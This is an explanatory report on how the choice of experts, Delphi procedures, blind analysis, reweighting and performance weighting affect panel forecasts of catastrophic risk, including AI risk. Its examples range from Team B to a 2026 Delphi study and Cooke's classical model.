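Choosing panel members for their views makes their verdict almost uninformative, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Soviet aims are more threatening than the NIE indicates. A panel of known pessimists might reach that conclusion 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Their verdict should then raise the reader's estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a panel chosen without regard to its views would reach the same conclusion 70% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, its verdict should raise the estimate to 70%. The pessimists may still have excellent arguments, but the reader has to assess those directly instead of relying on the panel's agreement.

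The exercise had no team arguing that the NIE exaggerated the threat. The Senate committee found that the official analysts held a broad spectrum of views, although the press treated the agencies as doves facing hawks. Senator Gary Hart, who called the exercise camouflage for a political effort, noted that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. Any concession to the B Team therefore moved the estimate from somewhere near the middle towards a graver view of the threat. A third team of people who thought the threat overstated would have shown whether the same evidence could support a milder reading just as well.

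The panel also rarely made claims specific enough to be scored or proved wrong. Its report raised "the possibility" of a threat that would peak, "say, in 1980 to 1983". On submarine detection, its members were certain only that the chances of Soviet success were "not zero". The Backfire forecast was easier to check because it included a number and a date, but it had no probability. If the panel had put a 70% chance on at least 400 bombers by early 1984, its Brier score would have been 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The rules provided for a review by senior officials soon after the exercise, but not for a comparison of the panel's forecasts with events.

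Leaks made it harder still to judge the work on its merits. The Boston Globe described the panel on 20 October, more than two weeks before the teams met. The New York Times ran the story on its front page on 26 December, less than a month before Jimmy Carter took office with plans to negotiate an arms treaty and cut defence spending. The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible for the leaks. Supporters and opponents of the treaty then argued over whether the panel had been set up to wreck it. Bush, who had approved the exercise, concluded that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy".

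### The technical panels

The procedure worked better for the panels on missile accuracy and air defence. The Senate committee called their exchanges with the A Team the most rewarding part of the exercise, with real give and take, while the debate on objectives was less conclusive. The technical questions were narrower and had more physical evidence, so members' general opinions of the Soviet Union were less able to affect the answers. Pipes recalls that the CIA had little trouble finding people for these panels, whereas his own panel needed political judgement as well as technical skill.

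A constructive discussion can still reach the wrong conclusion. Pipes's panel cited the accuracy panel's report in complaining that the NIEs had underestimated Soviet progress. If Podvig is right that American estimates came to overstate the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the accuracy panel may have pushed them in the wrong direction. The committee could not have known this in 1978, and it had chosen to review procedure, not whether the estimates were accurate.

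### Later challenges to official estimates

The Rumsfeld Commission of 1998 avoided some of Team B's faults. It reviewed a 1995 NIE, which had forecast that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous United States within 15 years. Congressional leaders of both parties helped choose its nine members, including Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Pipes's panel, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a critic of national missile defence. Their unanimous report was therefore better evidence than agreement among people picked for one view. The commission also published a summary, so the public did not have to rely on leaks.

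Its main forecast was still hard to score. The members concluded that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to do so, and warned that the United States might not know when they had decided. Without a start date, nobody can say when the five years ran out. The NIE's forecast had a fixed deadline of 2010 and was correct, since North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017.

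After failing to foresee the attack that began the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence service created a unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its members don't have to believe the case they make, so they need not be chosen for their beliefs, as the members of Pipes's panel were, and they can challenge an alarmist estimate as readily as a complacent one. But colleagues may find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know that somebody was assigned to make it.

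## Does the Delphi method reduce the influence of who is on the panel?

The Delphi method limits how much the members of a panel can influence one another, but it does not correct for how the organisers chose them. Organisers collect anonymous estimates over several rounds and show the panel a summary of its answers in between, so nobody can sway the others through rank or by talking the most. In most trials this gave more accurate estimates than an ordinary meeting. But the trials compared procedures, generally with similar people in each group, so they can't show whether Delphi helps when the whole panel leans one way.

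### Seven experts and an atomic attack

The method is named after Project Delphi, a series of experiments at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. In a 1951 study, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner choosing targets in American industry. Each expert estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. The study stayed secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published a shortened account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

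According to Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in how buildings withstand bombing, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. Dalkey and Helmer sent out five questionnaires, roughly a week apart. They asked the experts for reasons as well as numbers, passed on the responses without naming anyone, and invited the experts to reconsider. By the end, the estimates ranged from 167 to 360, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2.

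The attack never took place, so nobody could check whether this narrowing made the estimates more accurate. The narrowing also doesn't show that a different panel, such as seven air force officers, would have settled in the same range after answering the same questionnaires.

### What anonymity removes and what it leaves

The procedure later became more standardised. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, lists three features: anonymity, controlled feedback, and a statistic such as the median in place of a negotiated verdict. Panel members first estimate alone. The organisers then send everyone the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. They ask people outside that range to justify their estimates, circulate the justifications, collect counter-arguments and ask for new estimates. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*,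 used four questionnaires. Opinions normally still differ in the last round, since nobody has to agree.

Dalkey cited research showing that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that success in swaying a group is not significantly correlated with competence. Anonymous written answers remove the advantage of talking most. They also hide rank, which could have helped the junior CIA analyst who fell silent in front of Team B's generals and professors. Panelists can also keep unusual estimates without their colleagues knowing whose they are.

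Anonymity might also reduce reporting selection. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first the experts disputed that this could happen. Manheim challenged them to explain why it was impossible and to imagine what properties such a disease would need. They then gave reasonably similar answers, and only one still ruled it out. But they would not let Manheim quote them, because they thought that even discussing such events could harm their reputations. Experts like these might answer an anonymous questionnaire but refuse a survey that names them. However, an interviewer who argues with experts, as Manheim did, can influence them as much as a domineering colleague would.

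Panelists can conform to the majority even when responses are anonymous, because the feedback shows where most of the panel stands. Moving towards the middle is also less work than justifying an outlying estimate.

Anonymity also does not affect who accepts an invitation or who stays to the end. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, warns that a panel can lose interest if consensus takes too long. The people who drop out may mostly be those who think the risk is remote.

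### Do panels move towards the truth or towards the majority?

Researchers can measure accuracy by asking about quantities with known answers, such as figures from an almanac. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that panels usually converged on such questions and the median moved towards the true answer more often than not. In the RAND trials it describes, a wide initial spread of estimates usually narrowed with every round.

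Much of the improvement may come from thinking about the question twice. In one RAND experiment, 23 people answered 20 almanac questions, received feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 also answered twice, but without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. Answers converged by similar amounts in both groups on all but two questions, and the control group's second answers were just as accurate.

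Feedback did keep answers within the panel's initial range. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second answers lay inside the middle half of the first answers on all 20 questions, compared with 13 in the control group. This is a concern for estimator selection because the initial range depends on who is on the panel.

Extra rounds do not always help. In another experiment, ten graduate students answered some almanac questions by questionnaire and others in structured discussions. The questionnaire answers were somewhat more accurate, though the difference was significant on only one measure. However, the questionnaire answers were less accurate in the fourth round than in the second. Dalkey could not tell whether the students were tired or had already shared all the useful information by the second round.

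In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), another RAND researcher, called the Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended that institutions stop using it until experiments had established its principles. Sackman suspected that organisers tend to invite people they know or people their acquaintances recommend, because fewer of them refuse. Such people often think alike and may have an interest in promoting the subject. Published studies typically gave little or no information about how the organisers had chosen the panel.

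Sackman also doubted that experts forecast better than anyone else. In a 1972 study of future communication services in the home, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave much the same forecasts. Sackman's students ranked technological advances in roughly the same order as a RAND panel from some years earlier, with a typical correlation of about 0.70. Students can match experts' rankings and still give dates that differ from theirs by decades, and agreement about home communications need not extend to catastrophe. Who is on a panel would hardly matter if such agreement held generally, but on extinction the median expert and the median superforecaster in the XPT differed by a factor of six.

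Other studies Sackman cites suggest that the choice of panel does matter. A French team that collected medical forecasts found clusters of experts with consistent views and recommended analysing groups such as researchers, clinicians and surgeons separately.

In a 1969 study, two groups of experts separately answered the same 55 questions. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. One supporter of Delphi called this highly consistent. Sackman replied that it left a margin of seven years either way, which is a lot for events expected within 20 years. That margin applies to the gap between two panels. If both panels contribute equally to the gap, the standard deviation for one panel is 3.54 / √2, or 2.5 years, and its margin is about five years. Neither margin includes errors that the two groups shared.

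Early comparisons between Delphi and face-to-face meetings had conflicting results. In a 1966 dissertation, Delphi panels forecast 16 economic indicators better than discussion groups did, but Sackman objected that the discussion groups had no leader and had to follow a rigid timetable. In a 1970 study of a complex software task, people who met face to face made substantially better estimates than Delphi panels did.

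Gene Rowe and George Wright had more experiments to draw on for their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. They counted the studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the alternatives.

| Alternative | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate estimates without any exchange | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

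Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures. They also warned that laboratory versions often differed from the original method, for example in the panel's expertise. The counts are a good reason to prefer Delphi to an ordinary meeting of the same people, but they don't show that it can correct for a skewed panel.

The feedback people see between rounds seems to affect whether their forecasts improve. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, participants who saw other people's reasons changed their forecasts less readily than those who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be for the better. In a 2005 experiment, Rowe, Wright and McColl found that the majority strongly influenced people in the minority even when the majority was wrong. A panel that starts with a mistaken majority could therefore become less accurate as it converges.

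### The case for Delphi on existential risk

In their 2020 review, Beard and colleagues knew of no Delphi study that had produced a numerical estimate of existential risk, and they argued for using the method more. They rated Delphi and similar techniques above simple opinion surveys for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, but below them for ease of use. Such techniques can draw on several disciplines, require people to give reasons, and let them revise their first estimates. Beard and colleagues thought AI was a prime candidate for these techniques because researchers had relied so heavily on unstructured surveys.

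They also suggested the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"). Participants research a question and make a private first estimate. They then see the group's anonymised answers, discuss their differences directly, and make a final private estimate, which the organisers combine with the others. Unlike many Delphi studies, the protocol doesn't aim for consensus. Direct discussion makes it easier to clear up misunderstandings, but it also gives confident speakers another chance to sway the group, although participants can still disagree with them privately in their final estimates.

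Beard and colleagues concede that the choice of experts can bias a Delphi study. An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem could be. Suppose organisers recruit five people from each of two communities to estimate a risk. Those from the first community put it at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and those from the second at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Each community has its own panel, and in every new round each person moves halfway towards their panel's median.

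| Round | First panel: range | First panel: median | Second panel: range | Second panel: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% to 5% | 1% | 5% to 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.6% to 3% | 1% | 12.5% to 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% to 2% | 1% | 16.3% to 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.9% to 1.5% | 1% | 18.1% to 25% | 20% |

Each panel's range shrinks to an eighth of its original width, but the medians are still 20-fold apart and the ranges no longer overlap. Someone who read only one panel's report would see experts in close agreement and have no reason to suspect that another panel had agreed on a different estimate.

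A joint panel of all ten people would converge on 5%. If the organisers invited twice as many people with the first community's views, the panel would converge on 2%. Mixing communities therefore exposes the disagreement, but the panel's estimate still depends on each community's share of the members.

Real panel members also respond to reasons, which could bring the two communities closer. However, a panel can share only the evidence and arguments its members know. Dalkey pointed out that a group has at least as much information, and at least as much misinformation, as any one member. Even a mixed panel may not converge, since experts and superforecasters in the XPT's merged teams hardly changed one another's minds.

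The best remedy would be to recruit a Delphi panel from a neutral sampling frame, such as the list of machine-learning authors that Grace and colleagues used. But only 15% of those authors answered a one-off questionnaire, and more would probably drop out over several rounds.

### Panels on bioweapons and other hazards

In a Delphi study published in *Science* in 2015, Crystal Boddie and co-authors surveyed 59 experts on the bioweapons threat. On average, the experts put the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years at a little under 60%, but individual estimates covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Because the experts still disagreed so much, the average depended heavily on how many people of each opinion took part. An attack could count as large-scale without coming close to a global catastrophe. No large-scale attack is publicly known to have happened in the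 following decade. That is some evidence against the highest estimates, but a single outcome can't show whether the average was reasonable.

Researchers seem to have rarely used Delphi to estimate the probability of nuclear, climate or volcanic catastrophe. RAND's bombing study estimated a number of weapons, not the chance of a war. According to Beard and colleagues, Bamber and Aspinall asked experts the same question about sea-level rise from melting ice sheets twice, two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. This tested whether each expert's opinion was stable, not whether a panel would converge. Another team used Delphi to identify emerging issues in biological engineering, but did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

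### What 272 experts expected from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large Delphi study of AI, although it covered disasters much smaller than extinction. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 types of risk. In September 2025, for each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the panel's answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

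The panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments took no further AI-specific measures. Assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

| Risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
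| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel in a way that left plenty of room for estimator selection. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 or so members, about 40% of the panel, must have come through a public self-nomination form or outreach on professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who put themselves forward may be more concerned than other experts.

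Refusals before the first round could have mattered more than dropout between rounds. Suppose the 163 invitees who took part put a risk at 20% on average, and the 663 who did not would have put it at 5%. The average for all 826 would then be 8%. By contrast, if the 214 people who finished the study averaged 20% and the 58 who left early averaged 5%, the full panel would still average about 17%.

Panelists also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially worried about their own area, but one result does not fit that pattern. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when everyone could name three top concerns from the full list, but only twentieth in severity when rated by people who claimed expertise in it. The two questions measured different things, but the result suggests that specialists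 are not always the most alarmed.

### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

The panel's figures are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments and LEAP. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament figures at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% or 1% by 2030, depending on how fast AI progresses. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi study's definition required more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, gives the collapse of democratic norms or privacy as examples of intangible harm. The tournaments and LEAP used the usual threshold of about 800 million deaths.

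The difference in deaths alone could account for a factor of more than 20. If each tenfold rise in the death toll makes a disaster three times as rare, a threshold 800 times as high, or about 2.9 factors of ten, would make such disasters 3^2.9, or about 24, times as rare. The panel's highest figure, 21.5%, would then fall to 0.9%, close to LEAP's estimate for rapid progress. The assumed rate is a guess, and some of the 21.5% must come from outcomes that meet the threshold without a million deaths.

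The financial threshold is easier to reach, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. Someone who added up losses over the five years could count a risk as catastrophic if it cost slightly more than $20 billion a year, even without any single disaster. This may partly explain why environmental harm still had a 12% chance of being catastrophic with pragmatic measures in place.

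A LEAP question with the same financial threshold provides a rough check on the Delphi panel's estimates. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by the end of 2050. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 18% over five years, which is within the range of the panel's estimates for individual risks.

This doesn't show that the two panels would agree on the same question. LEAP's figure covers every kind of AI harm, while the Delphi panel's 21.5% is for one risk out of 24, so its estimate for a catastrophe from any of them must be at least that high. LEAP's event also requires only 50 deaths, which should have raised its estimate. But some of the difference may arise because Saeri and colleagues report means and LEAP's figure is a median. Definitions probably explain most of the gap with the tournaments, but the choice of panel could still explain a substantial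 part. Saeri and colleagues could have separated the two by randomly assigning half of their panel to estimate the chance of 800 million deaths.

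## Can blind aggregation correct a lopsided pool?

Blind aggregation cannot correct a lopsided pool. An analyst who combines estimates without knowing who gave them has to count everyone equally, so an overrepresented group stays overrepresented. Blinding can, however, stop the analyst from picking whichever method favours one side. To correct the skew, the analyst has to weight groups differently, which requires knowing how common each group is in the field.

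People use the word "blind" for three precautions, and a study can take any one of them without the other two. Forecasters may answer without seeing one another's numbers, which keeps their estimates independent during the study. Organisers may hide forecasters' names, as in a Delphi study. Analysts may decide how to combine the forecasts before they can see what result their choices will produce.

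### Hiding the result from the analyst

Physicists have the most experience with hiding results from analysts while they work. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe how Frank Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1932. The calculation depended on an angle inside the apparatus, which Dunnington asked a machinist to make close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Dunnington did not learn the true angle until the rest of the work was finished, and so could not tell before then whether a correction brought the answer closer to the expected one.

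Without such a precaution, researchers tend to search for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop searching when it looks right. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were all off in the same direction, by about 17 kilometres per second, and a later review suggested this habit as the cause. Klein and Roodman also examined about 80 measurements of four quantities in particle physics and found that the results lay closer to the averages accepted at the time than to the better values found later. They acknowledge that unnoticed flaws in shared techniques could have caused the same pattern.

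Small choices can add up. In one of their examples, an analyst applies ten filters to 2,500 events, and each filter should keep 90% of them. If the analyst tunes each filter to keep 1% more events than it should, the combined surplus is about three standard errors and looks like a discovery.

The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, used a more elaborate method than Dunnington's. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about the size of the effect. KTeV's software added a secret random number to the result and, in the early stages, could also reverse its sign. The physicists could see that a correction had changed the result, but not whether it had moved towards one of the earlier ones. They removed the secret number only a week before announcing the result.

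In 2015 the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. Software can hide results by adding noise, shifting the numbers or scrambling the labels (Stanford News, 2015). MacCoun told Stanford News that researchers may run more analyses after seeing the real results, but must report those analyses as "post-blind" and therefore less credible. He thought the method especially valuable for highly politicised subjects.

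An analyst who pools forecasts of catastrophe has a lot of room to favour a side. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies common pooling rules to four categories of extinction forecasts from the XPT. The highest result was between 12 and 179 times the lowest, depending on the category. Between 3% and 6% of the forecasts were exactly zero, and a single zero reduces a geometric mean to zero, so an analyst who uses one must drop the zeros or replace them. At least two-thirds of the zeros in every category came from superforecasters, so dropping them would mostly remove sceptics.

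No catastrophe forecasting study appears to have blinded its analysts or publicly registered its pooling rule before the forecasts came in. The XPT report explains why it focuses on medians, and its reasons may be good, but readers can't check whether the organisers chose the median before seeing the data.

Even if a study did this, blinding would solve "one and only one problem", as Klein and Roodman put it. Blinding does not stop a physicist from being misled by a faulty detector, or an analyst from being misled by a panel made up mostly of worried people.

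### Keeping forecasters apart

The usual argument for collecting estimates separately is that independent errors cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people can see one another's answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question.

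Seeing other answers made the students more confident and their estimates much more alike, but it didn't make the groups' collective estimates significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who relied on that range was more likely to be misled.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

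squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The group's average guess is 9, so its squared error is 1. This equals the average individual squared error (10) minus the variance of the guesses (9). If the variance falls while the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that they had.

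*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger online experiment. Participants looked at pictures and estimated, for example, the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. They answered once alone and then twice more after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some groups of 40, everyone had four connections. In others, one person was connected to all the rest, who had no other connections. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

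In the groups with equal connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, but the error of the group's mean also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with a decrease in 12 of 13 trials. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the experiment, reports that the control groups' means did not significantly improve. The gain probably arose because people who started out more accurate changed their answers less and pulled the others towards them. In the groups with one central person, the result depended on that person's first answer. When that answer pulled the group away from the truth, the error of the mean rose by 19%.

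Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that unequal influence tended to help when the first answers included a long tail of very high ones, and equal influence tended to help when they did not. Independent answers are therefore not always more accurate. For catastrophes, the safer course is still for forecasters to answer alone before exchanging views, and for organisers to publish both sets of numbers, because nobody can check whether the people who hold out against the group are the accurate ones.

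Answering independently also did not correct errors that the Zurich students shared. The median of their first answers, which they gave before seeing anyone else's, was too low on all six questions and less than half the true figure on two of the crime questions. Keeping members of a risk community apart for an afternoon would likewise not change the beliefs they brought with them, whether they held those beliefs when they joined or acquired them over years of socialisation.

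### How much the pooling rule matters

The Zurich data also show how much can depend on the pooling rule. The true number of murders was 198. The students' median was 170 and their geometric mean 174, but a few enormous guesses pushed the arithmetic mean to 838.

To combine probabilities, many forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each of *n* forecasts to odds, multiplies them, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. Forecasts of 10% and 1% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, which combine to about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%.

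The geometric mean has the advantage of responding consistently to evidence. If every forecaster accepts a finding that multiplies their odds by ten, the pooled odds also rise tenfold, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. That mean makes sense if one expert is right and the analyst has no idea which, because a 50% chance of 10% and a 50% chance of 1% amount to 5.5%. It also keeps a few extremely low forecasts from outweighing a much higher one.

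The community of 39 people from the start of this report shows what each rule does to a lopsided pool. Thirty members estimate 20% and nine estimate 1%, while in the field they came from, 10% of people estimate 20% and 90% estimate 1%.

| Pooling rule | All 39 counted equally | Reweighted to the field's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Median | 20% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.7% | 1.4% |

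Among the 39, switching from one aggregation rule to another changes the answer by less than a factor of two, while reweighting changes it by a factor of 5 to 20. An analyst who registered any of these rules in advance and applied it blindly would still report at least 10.7%, more than three times the field's mean.

The pooling rule can matter as much as the panel's composition. The members in this example give only two answers, 20-fold apart, but the XPT's forecasts ranged over many orders of magnitude. On the XPT's extinction questions, the medians of experts and superforecasters differed by factors of about 6 to 100, no more than the gaps between pooling rules. A study whose forecasts vary that widely needs both a fixed pooling rule and a balanced panel.

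### Weights for groups

To reweight a pool, an analyst weights each person by their group's share of the field divided by its share of the pool. People who estimate 1% make up 90% of the field but only 23% of the pool, so each counts as 3.9 people, while each person who estimates 20% counts as 0.13. Nine people then carry 90% of the weight, so the result is about as precise as a survey of 11 people.

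However, the example sorts people by their answers, which a real analyst can't do because the share of the field that would say 20% is the very thing the study is meant to measure. The analyst has to group people by some other trait whose frequency in the field can be looked up, such as subfield. Reweighting then removes only the part of the skew tied to that trait.

Suppose the same field of 1,000 people has two subfields, and worried people are more common in the smaller one.

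| | Smaller subfield | Larger subfield |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 200 | 800 |
| Of these, people who say 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Community members who say 20% | 24 | 6 |
| Community members who say 1% | 1 | 8 |
| Mean among community members | 19.2% | 9.1% |

Weighting the two means by subfield size gives 0.2 × 19.2% + 0.8 × 9.1%, or about 11%. That is lower than 15.6% but still nearly four times the true 2.9%, because within each subfield, worried people were also far more likely to join. Reweighting would give the right answer only if participants from each subfield held the same range of views as their colleagues who stayed out.

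A trait more closely tied to the belief would work better. In the XPT, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so an analyst could weight attendees and non-attendees separately. But nobody seems to know what share of all biosecurity or nuclear specialists have attended one. Reweighting is easier in machine learning, where conference programmes list the researchers. For example, authors who had studied in Asia replied to the 2023 AI Impacts survey at 84% of the average rate, so weighting each of their responses by 1/0.84, or 1.19, would restore their share.

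### A procedure that combines the two

A study could blind its analyst and also correct for the known part of the skew. *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in experimental psychology, points out that the method needs at least two parties, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. For a forecast of catastrophe, the work could go as follows:

1. Before anyone forecasts, the organisers define the groups by traits other than opinions about the risk and estimate each group's share of the field from an outside list. They publicly register the groups, the weights, the pooling rule and the treatment of zeros and incomplete answers.
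2. Forecasters answer alone and state which groups they belong to.
3. The data manager removes the names, replaces the group labels with codes and shuffles the codes among the forecasters. Codes alone would not be enough, since an analyst could guess that the group with the highest numbers was the risk community.
4. The data manager also converts the forecasts to log odds, adds a secret constant and may reverse their order, as KTeV's software did. The analyst can then see that some answers are extreme, but not whether removing them would raise or lower the estimate.
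5. The analyst writes and tests the code on the disguised data, then freezes it. The data manager restores the real data, and the analyst runs the code once.
6. The organisers publish the weighted and unweighted results and each group's own figure. They label any later change as post-blind.

The main weakness of this method is the choice of weights. Anyone who follows the debate about AI already knows which groups tend to give high estimates, so an organiser could favour a side by choosing the groups or their shares before any forecasts arrived. Registration would make that choice public but not neutral. People from both camps could negotiate the shares in advance, as in an adversarial collaboration, and the organisers could publish a result for each side's figures if the camps failed to agree. In the original example, the mean is about 2% if worried people make up 5% of the field and 4.8%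 if they make up 20%.

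## Can past accuracy be used to reweight a pool of experts?

Weighting experts by how accurately they have answered questions with known answers can improve a panel's estimates of similar quantities. It has done little for estimates of extinction risk, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters in the XPT held much the same views on long-run risk. The method is still attractive because the analyst does not have to decide how large a share of the field each group makes up.

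Weighting experts by past accuracy corrects a skewed panel only if the overrepresented people do worse on the accuracy test. Suppose worried experts are three times as likely as others to join a panel, and both groups score equally well. Each person then gets about the same weight, and the panel stays just as skewed.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-tested version, known as the classical model, in the late 1980s. Experts answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field that the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers to. For each question they give three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 20, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 80.

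The three numbers create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The *calibration score* measures how far an expert's results depart from those shares. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. If *N* is the number of questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in a bin and *p* the share that should have, then

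*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 is strong evidence of poor calibration.

Very wide intervals would usually contain the true answer but be useless, so the model also scores precision. For each question, the analyst sets a range of possible answers and calculates the share *r* of that range that each bin covers. The *information score* is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the seed questions.

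In an invented example, three experts give intervals for ten seed questions whose answers are all percentages. Every interval is centered near 50%. Expert A's intervals are 60 percentage points wide, B's are 40 and C's are 10.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 47% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.173 | 53% |
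| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

For expert A, the sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives a *T* of 1.5 and a calibration score of 0.68. B is less well calibrated than A but gets slightly more weight because B is more precise. C's intervals should have contained nine of the ten answers but contained four. A cut-off of 0.05 removes C, who would otherwise have had only 1% of the weight.

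If the panel had ten experts like C alongside A and B, equal weighting would give those ten 83% of the total weight, while the classical model would give them none. Performance weighting could therefore correct for selection, provided that the people who crowd into a field are also overconfident.

### Does it beat equal weights?

In 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on the seed questions, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the same studies. Performance weights typically scored 3.4 times as high on the combined measure of calibration and information.

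That comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours the method. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested it on questions that had played no part in the weighting by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

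Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied with a different test. In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, Cooke set the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least 20 only about once in 200 attempts.

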